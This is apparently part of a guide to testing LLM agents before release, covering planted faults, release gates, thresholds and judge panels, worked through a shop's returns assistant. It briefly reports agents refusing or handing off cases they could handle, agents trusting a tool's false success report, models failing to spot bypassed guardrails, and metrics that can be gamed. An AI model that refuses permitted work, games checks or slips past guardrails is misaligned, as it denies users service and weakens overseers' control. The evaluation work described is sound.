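Published incidents are a biased sample, too. If testing stops 95 of 100 faults before release, the public can hear only about the other five, and a table of those five would make it look as if the tests caught nothing. Monitoring looks better than it should, because a company can write only about failures that someone noticed.

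The sample is also narrow. Both companies have enough users to produce many complaints within days, and both found a cause and chose to publish it. None of the failures centered on citations, data formats or stated confidence, so the table has many "could not" entries for grounding, schema parsing and calibration. Those entries are little evidence of how useful the methods are for other products.

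### Planting faults on purpose

A team can avoid some of this bias by planting faults in a test copy of its product and counting how many its checks find. Software engineers call this mutation testing. The results include faults that the checks catch, which a collection of incidents leaves out.

In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) made 1,084 mutants of ten products in which several agents share the work. Each mutant had one fault, such as a broken tool, a missing handover between agents or a lifted restriction. They ran each test three times and counted a fault as caught if at least two runs differed from the original product's usual behavior.

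A test suite that imitated ordinary task-success tests caught 56% of the faults that changed which tools or handovers the agents used, and one that imitated developers' quick basic tests caught 72%. When a fault let an agent use a forbidden tool, the two suites caught 50% and 56%. Both suites asked agents only for permitted actions, and agents seldom try forbidden ones unprompted. A third suite, which included requests for forbidden actions, scored 100%, but only because the study excluded faults that this suite could not detect. Some of the catches may be due to variation between runs.

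Checking only the final answer misses many faults in retrieval products. In *From Logs to Faults* (2026), Naveed, Barnett and colleagues planted faults in 480 runs of five such products. Judges with access to the right answers confirmed a fault at the intended step in 322 runs, but only 128 of those ended in a wrong answer. The answer was wrong in 49 of 50 runs where the fault removed the necessary passages from the search results, but in only 3 of 74 where it misspelled the key name in the search query. A misspelling that is harmless for one question could still matter for another that gives the search less information.

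Plausible errors are harder for agents to handle than obvious ones. *AgentCheck* (2026) altered the replies that tools sent to five agent configurations. The agents passed 92% of the tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only 48% of those in which it returned faulty data.

In *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), one planted fault made an airline booking tool report success without changing the reservation. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of those runs they never looked at the reservation again, so most of these failures came from not checking. They ignored evidence in only 17, where they had already seen that the reservation was unchanged.

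Finding the cause from logs is hard even when the fault is known to exist. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted ten types of fault in five multi-agent systems and asked models to identify each type from the record of a single run. The best model was right 24.8% of the time. The models almost never recognized a bypassed guardrail, and giving them the record of a normal run for comparison didn't solve the problem.

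Tests with planted faults probably overstate how well a method finds real ones. Naveed and colleagues gave logs to two general coding agents and asked them to find the faulty steps. Claude Code found 69% of these steps in runs with planted faults and 46% in ordinary runs, where the faults arose on their own. Codex found 74% and 40%. The researchers suggest that some planted changes, such as a wrong year in a search query, are easier to spot.

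Planting a fault is a good way to find out whether a particular check works at all. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a developer who recreated past failures to confirm that the corresponding tests would fail. The same project had several monitors that checked whether steps in the backup process had happened, but not whether a usable backup existed.

The shop could plant a dozen faults in test copies of the returns assistant. It might delete the rule on sale items, swap two policy pages, or have the payment system report a refund it never made. Someone who didn't write the checks should choose the faults, so the faults aren't limited to ones the checks already cover. The shop should also include several unaltered copies, because a check that flags those too isn't detecting the faults.

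## Combining the methods into a release decision

The shop learns from planted faults which of its checks work, but it still has to turn their results into one decision about the candidate: release it, hold it for more testing, or roll it back if customers already have it. For that, the shop needs a sequence of checks and a rule for what each result means. Jarmak advises writing down the rule before the first run, because otherwise a team can excuse a bad score in a release it likes.

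### Building the suite

Anthropic recommends starting a first suite with 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures, which is enough because early changes to a product tend to have large effects. Good sources are bug reports, support requests and whatever the developers already check by hand. Each task needs a clear criterion and a reference solution, a known good output that passes every grader. If the reference solution fails, the task or a grader is broken.

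The suite also needs cases where the product should not act. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its chat product, it included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions the model can answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. A suite with only the first kind would reward a model that searches for everything. For the same reason, the shop needs tasks with late returns, requests to send a refund to someone else's card, and customers who only want to know how much they would get back.

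An agent can also fail by being too cautious. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) counts "avoidable abstentions", cases that an agent refuses or hands over even though it has the evidence and authority to act. Without a limit on these, a product could pass its safety tests by sending every customer to a person.

### The order of the checks

The shop should run the cheapest checks first, so that a broken candidate fails before it has cost much:

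1. Run schema checks and ordinary software tests. If the candidate writes "40 euros", the developers fix that before measuring anything else.
2. Run the suite once with the grounding checks and task graders, and read the failures.
3. Compare the candidate with the current release over several trials of every task.
4. Perturb the inputs, for example with typos and reworded requests.
5. Ablate whatever changed, which here means testing the new model and the shorter prompt separately.
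6. Check calibration, and refit the correction that the shop applies to stated confidence.
7. Release the candidate to a small share of customers as a canary.
8. Widen the release or roll it back.
9. Turn every incident into a new task.

The third step requires a current release that still runs. Jarmak warns against comparing a candidate with scores from an old report, because test environments and outside services change. If the current release fails tasks it used to pass, the shop should find out why before judging the candidate. A fault in the test setup should stop the release, even though the affected trials don't count against the candidate.

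Song recommends keeping a release manifest that records the exact versions of the model, prompt, tools and policies in each release, and rolling them all back together. If the shop restored old payment code that expects euros but kept a prompt that reports amounts in cents, a €40 refund would become €4,000. A rollback also requires the old model to be available. If the provider is retiring it, the shop has to test the replacement as a new release while the old model still works.

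### What runs when, and what it costs

Few teams can afford to run every check on every change. Song runs 5 to 15% of the suite on each code change. This subset contains every safety task, every task about the rule the developers are changing, past failures they have fixed, and a few ordinary cases. Song advises against saving money by testing with a weaker model, because models differ in how well they follow instructions.

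The shop could divide its checks as follows. The costs are invented and assume 3 cents per trial.

| Check | When it runs | Trials | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema and software tests on stored replies | Every change | 0 | Almost nothing |
| 30 tasks, three trials each | Every change | 90 | €3 |
| Both releases on 200 tasks, five trials each | Every release | 2,000 | €60 |
| Calibration, using the trials above | Every release | 0 | Almost nothing |
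| Five altered versions of every task | New model or prompt | 1,000 | €30 |
| New model with old prompt, and old model with new prompt | Both change together | 2,000 | €60 |
| Expert labels for 100 replies from each release | New model or judge | 0 | About 10 hours |
| Canary release | Every release | 0 | Days of waiting, and some customers' errors |

A release that changes both the model and the prompt needs 5,000 trials for the comparison, perturbations and ablation, at a cost of €150. The expert's time probably costs more.

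Some products can cost far more to test than others. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of a check that runs 50 scenarios with 100 trials each, for a total of 5,000 trials. At $5 to $15 per trial for a complex agent, the check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The paper's own experiments cost much less, at $227 for 7,605 trials, or about 3 cents each.

Sequential testing stops a test early if the evidence is strong enough, as Pocock's method does for A/B tests. In Bhardwaj's experiments, it reduced the number of trials by 78%. The reduction is smaller when the true difference is close to the smallest one the team cares about, because clear evidence then takes more trials. Bhardwaj also adds "inconclusive" to the usual verdicts of pass and fail, for cases with too few trials to decide.

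### Setting thresholds

A fixed minimum score is easy to set but can allow a large drop in quality. If the shop released any candidate scoring above 80%, the assistant's score could fall from 90% to 81% and still pass. The shop should also limit how far a candidate's score may fall below the current release's.

This limit is called a margin, and choosing one means deciding how much harm is acceptable. If the shop's 20,000 monthly conversations resembled the suite, a 2-point fall would mean 400 more failures a month. A smaller margin protects customers better but requires more trials. With 200 tasks and 8 trials per task, the test has an 80% chance of showing that a candidate exactly as good as the current release is within 2 points of it. A 1-point margin requires 32 trials per task for the same chance.

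Severe failures need their own threshold. Song requires safety tasks to pass every one of three to five trials, and suggests that 95% of ordinary tasks should meet the same standard. Song doesn't test these thresholds on a real model in either of the two case studies. For refunds to the wrong person, the shop should allow no failures, though after 200 trials without one, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

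Separate thresholds also stop improvements in one area from hiding losses in another. In Song's example, a new version raises accuracy from 86% to 91% but makes 4% more errors on a compliance rule, such as one against leaking personal data. An overall score would favor the new version. *AgentDevel* (2026) looks at the individual tasks that changed from pass to fail, which an average can hide.

#### More gates block more good releases

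A gate is a check that can stop a release, and every gate sometimes stops a good one. If five independent gates each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one blocks a sound release is:

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

Lowering each gate's false-alarm rate to 1% would reduce this to 5%, but the gates would then miss more real regressions unless the shop ran more trials.

Spotify's rule for A/B tests deals with this problem by giving metrics different roles. Under the rule, described in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024), at least one "success metric" must improve, and the test must show that no "guardrail" has worsened by more than a set margin. Each additional success metric is another chance to release a useless change by luck, so it calls for a stricter significance level. Additional guardrails don't, because they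 can only make a release harder. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example with 2 success metrics and 10 guardrails, where the 5% significance level should be divided by 2, not by 12.

A release that must pass several guardrails needs more data. If a harmless release has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it will pass all five only 33% of the time. To raise the overall chance to about 80%, it needs a 96% chance of passing each one, which takes roughly 75% more trials.

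#### How often simple rules fail

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte et al., 2026) simulated release decisions on suites of 20 to 200 tasks. In one set of simulations, the candidate was truly 5 points worse than the current version. A simple rule released the candidate if its score was no more than 3 points lower. A stricter rule blocked the release if the estimated probability that the candidate was more than 3 points worse was at least 40%. With 20 tasks, the simple rule released 42% of these worse candidates and the stricter rule released 33%. With 200 tasks, the rates were 29% and 22%.

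With 200 tasks, the stricter rule also stopped more candidates that were exactly as good as the current version: 24%, compared with 18% for the simple rule. Each simulated version attempted each task only once, and the comparison wasn't paired, so the shop should do better with five paired trials. Still, a rule that treats a 3-point difference between two single runs as meaningful will often be wrong.

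Zeloni and colleagues also tested whether judges could detect ungrounded answers. GPT-4.1 nano returned perfectly formatted verdicts with plausible explanations, but it separated grounded from ungrounded answers only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60. In their system, a new judge can send a release to a person, but it can block one only after validation on labeled cases, preferably 100 or more.

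### When checks miss the same faults

Anthropic compares layers of evaluation to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice catches a fault that slips through a hole in another, but only if the holes are in different places.

Suppose three checks miss 30%, 40% and 50% of one kind of fault. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%, of these faults. But if the three checks use the same judge, and that judge can't detect a fifth of these faults, all three miss at least 20%, and adding more checks that rely on that judge won't reduce that minimum.

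Using different models as judges helps less than one might expect because their errors overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer from 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

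Kohli calculates how many independent judges would be worth as much as the panel:

effective judges = k / [ 1 + (k − 1) × r ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli chose many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible answers. But the panel was also worth only about two judges on a separate test of choosing the better of two replies.

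Checks that use different evidence are more likely to have different blind spots. For the shop, a database query, a schema check and an expert's reading are a better combination than three judges. The shop can plant faults to measure how often the checks miss the same ones. If it plants 50 faults and the three checks miss 15, 20 and 25 of them, all three should miss about 3 of the same faults if their misses are independent. If all three miss the same 10, the checks share a weakness, and the shop should look at what those 10 have in common.

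### Deciding the assistant's case

Earlier examples gave the candidate several invented scores. For the final decision, suppose it passes the schema and grounding checks, then scores 88.5% with five trials per task, against 90% for the current release. The shop has fixed its rule in advance, based on the 95% interval for the difference between the two:

- If the whole interval is above −2 points, release the candidate.
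- If it isn't, and the whole interval is below zero, reject the candidate.
- In any other case, hold the release and continue to twenty trials per task.

The variance formula for repeated runs on a fixed suite gives a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the interval is −3.3 to +0.3. The candidate could be more than 3 points worse or slightly better, so the shop holds it. Such holds will be common, because even an equally good candidate has only about a 61% chance of meeting the release condition after five trials.

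During the hold, the developers should read the tasks that got worse. A fall of 1.5 points is 15 fewer passes in 1,000 trials. The lost passes could be spread over the 32 tasks that sometimes fail, or come from three tasks that used to pass every time and now always fail. Those three would be clear regressions, and the shop could reject the candidate without running more trials.

Suppose the losses are spread out and the fall is still 1.5 points after twenty trials. The interval is then −2.4 to −0.6. The candidate is worse on these tasks, and the shop can't rule out a fall of more than 2 points, so it rejects the candidate. The additional 6,000 trials cost €180. If the ablation shows that one of the two changes is harmless, the developers can submit it alone.

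This result applies only to the 200 tasks. For new tasks of the same kind, the interval at twenty trials would still run from −3.6 to +0.6. The shop can reasonably reject a release that does worse on known cases. If the new model were much cheaper, the shop might instead write more tasks to find out whether the loss extends to other customers.

### A release gate over 38 runs

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, provides a rare record of such a process in use. The product was an internal marketing assistant made up of eight agents, not yet available to outside customers. Over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, each change to the main code triggered a run of the suite, which grew from 59 to 133 tasks. The largest version took about 13 minutes. Five gates decided each result:

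| Gate | Threshold | Results over 38 runs | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | At least 80% | 91.5% to 100% | 0 |
| Context kept between messages | At least 90% | 100% every time | 0 |
| Response time that 95% of replies stay within | Under 15 seconds | 8.0 to 14.6 seconds | 0 |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96% to 100% | 0 |
| Evidence coverage | At least 80% | 50% to 100% | 2 |

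The gate promoted a version if it met all five thresholds and rolled it back if any measure fell below 70% of its target. For evidence coverage, which is the share of replies with a citation among tasks that require the product to look something up, that cutoff was 56%. The gate held any other version for people to investigate. It promoted 36 versions, rolled back 2 and held none.

Both rollbacks happened because a separate evidence gate caught a problem that the main score missed. Evidence coverage was 50% in runs where task success was 100%. Maiorano then recalculated all 38 decisions with some gates removed. Removing the safety gate changed no decisions, but without the evidence gate every version would have passed.

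The study is weaker evidence that the gate makes good decisions in general. It covers only one product. Both rollbacks came in the first two runs, and the gate then approved 36 versions in a row. Maiorano notes that no approved version led to a later rollback, but the gate itself made those later decisions. No outside customers, who might have found faults the gate missed, were using the product. The recalculation shows which gate caused the rollbacks, but it doesn't show whether the two versions were bad.

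Maiorano also doesn't report how many tasks the 50% is based on. If only two tasks required a citation, one missing citation would have lowered coverage to 50%. With a 90% chance of a citation on each of two tasks, at least one would lack it 19% of the time. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because coverage was 50% in both of the first two runs and 100% in each of the next 31. A consistent fault that someone then fixed fits that pattern better.

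The evidence gate checks for a citation but not whether the source supports the claim. It would count the returns assistant's invented €5 voucher as covered, because that claim had a citation. Maiorano acknowledges that the measure can be gamed and suggests a separate check of the sources for legal uses, which the shop also needs.

Maiorano compared the gate's verdicts with those of two people and a judge model on 60 replies, of which the gate had failed 20 and passed 40. The judge and the gate agreed on 63% of them, and kappa was only 0.13. The gate had failed 16 of the 20 for slowness and 4 for faults such as using the wrong agent. A judge that reads only the text can't detect either kind of problem, which explains why it accepted 13 of the failed replies and supports Maiorano's view that the two checks complement each other.

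The other disagreements are more worrying because the judge rejected 9 of the 40 replies that the gate had passed, for problems such as invented product features and text that broke off. The gate reported an average task success of 97.9%. If the judge was right and those 40 replies were typical, the true figure would be about 76%, which is below the gate's threshold. This estimate is rough because the judge also had limited agreement with the two people (kappas of 0.44 and 0.15), but the gate agreed with them even less (0.17 and 0.00).

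An earlier paper by Maiorano tested a different gate by removing important safety instructions from the prompt of a system that handles support tickets. The share of replies that followed policy fell by 97 percentage points on one set of tickets and 93 on another, and the gate blocked both versions. Any working gate should catch a fall that large, so the test gives little evidence that this one would catch smaller falls.

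### How GitHub decided

GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a different approach, in which the team defined its decision before adjusting the model. GitHub scans code for passwords and access keys that programmers have published by mistake, and wanted a model to remove false alarms. The team had to decide whether the system could reduce false alarms and still catch enough real secrets to be safe.

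This question gave the measures an order of importance. The team looked for the largest reduction in false alarms among versions whose recall, the share of real secrets caught, stayed within a fixed limit. Speed, cost and reliability also had to be acceptable. Maiorano's gates don't include a measure to improve, so they can show that a version is acceptable but not which of two acceptable versions is better. GitHub's arrangement resembles Spotify's, with one measure to improve and several that must not get much worse.

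GitHub reran the evaluation after every meaningful change to the model, prompt, inputs or surrounding code. It made one major change at a time and recorded the versions used in each run. By this standard, the shop should have started by testing its new model and shorter prompt separately. It would then have needed the later ablation only if it wanted to measure how the two changes interacted.

The team also read the errors and sorted them by cause. In some cases, the model gave a plausible explanation of the wrong text because another string nearby looked more like a secret. A test set with only one candidate per example would have hidden this problem. The team also didn't treat users' actions as correct answers. A programmer who dismisses an alert may have replaced the key or accepted the risk, so a dismissal doesn't prove that the alert was false. The same caution applies to the shop's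 reversed refunds.

GitHub used a judge mainly to decide which cases people should review. Clear cases went through automatically, while people reviewed uncertain or important ones and a sample of the rest. This limits the harm from a judge's mistakes, but only if the sample is large enough to reveal the mistakes it makes confidently.

The final version produced 95% fewer false alarms on the test data and kept recall within its limit. GitHub treated this as enough evidence to begin an experiment with real users, not as proof that the system would work for them. The company didn't report the recall limit, the size of the test set or the results of that experiment, so outsiders can learn from the process but can't judge how well the test results predicted real use.

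### Keeping the suite useful

A suite becomes less informative as developers use it. Suppose they try 20 equally good prompts, running the suite once for each. The standard error of a single run is 1.4 points, so the best of the 20 will score about 2.6 points above its true rate by luck. Running the suite again with the winning prompt would remove this advantage, but it wouldn't reveal whether developers had fitted the prompt to the particular tasks, for example by adding a line about kettles with cracked lids.

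To detect that, the shop needs tasks that developers don't see while they work. Song keeps a protected set for the final comparison and forbids any automatic prompt optimizer from changing the criteria used to score it. A small protected set can reveal only severe overfitting. With 50 tasks and five trials each, the standard error for new tasks is about 3.4 points, so a prompt could lose several points on unfamiliar cases without the shop noticing. Recent customer messages are a good source of further tasks.

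In Song's process, the team adds a failure found in live use to the slice that runs on every change. Once developers have fixed the failure, the team adds it to the permanent suite. The team may retire a task when the policy behind it changes, but never to make a release pass.

Adding hard cases makes scores from different months difficult to compare. Task success in Maiorano's study declined as the suite grew, which Maiorano attributes to harder tasks. Without a fixed set of tasks, it is hard to rule out that the product also got worse. Jarmak recommends running the old and new versions of a suite side by side for a while and reporting results on the tasks they share.

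A suite can also become too easy, or saturated. The 164 tasks that the returns assistant always passes can't show an improvement, and the other 36 leave room for a gain of at most 10 points. Anthropic reports that Qodo, a code-review software company, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its own short coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer work, and that Qodo then built a new set of tests. The shop could likewise write harder requests, such as one about an order with three items, one of them a gift and one already returned.

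Someone has to be responsible for this work. At Anthropic, a dedicated team maintains the testing software, while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks. For the shop, the people who answer customers' complaints are probably the best source of new tasks.
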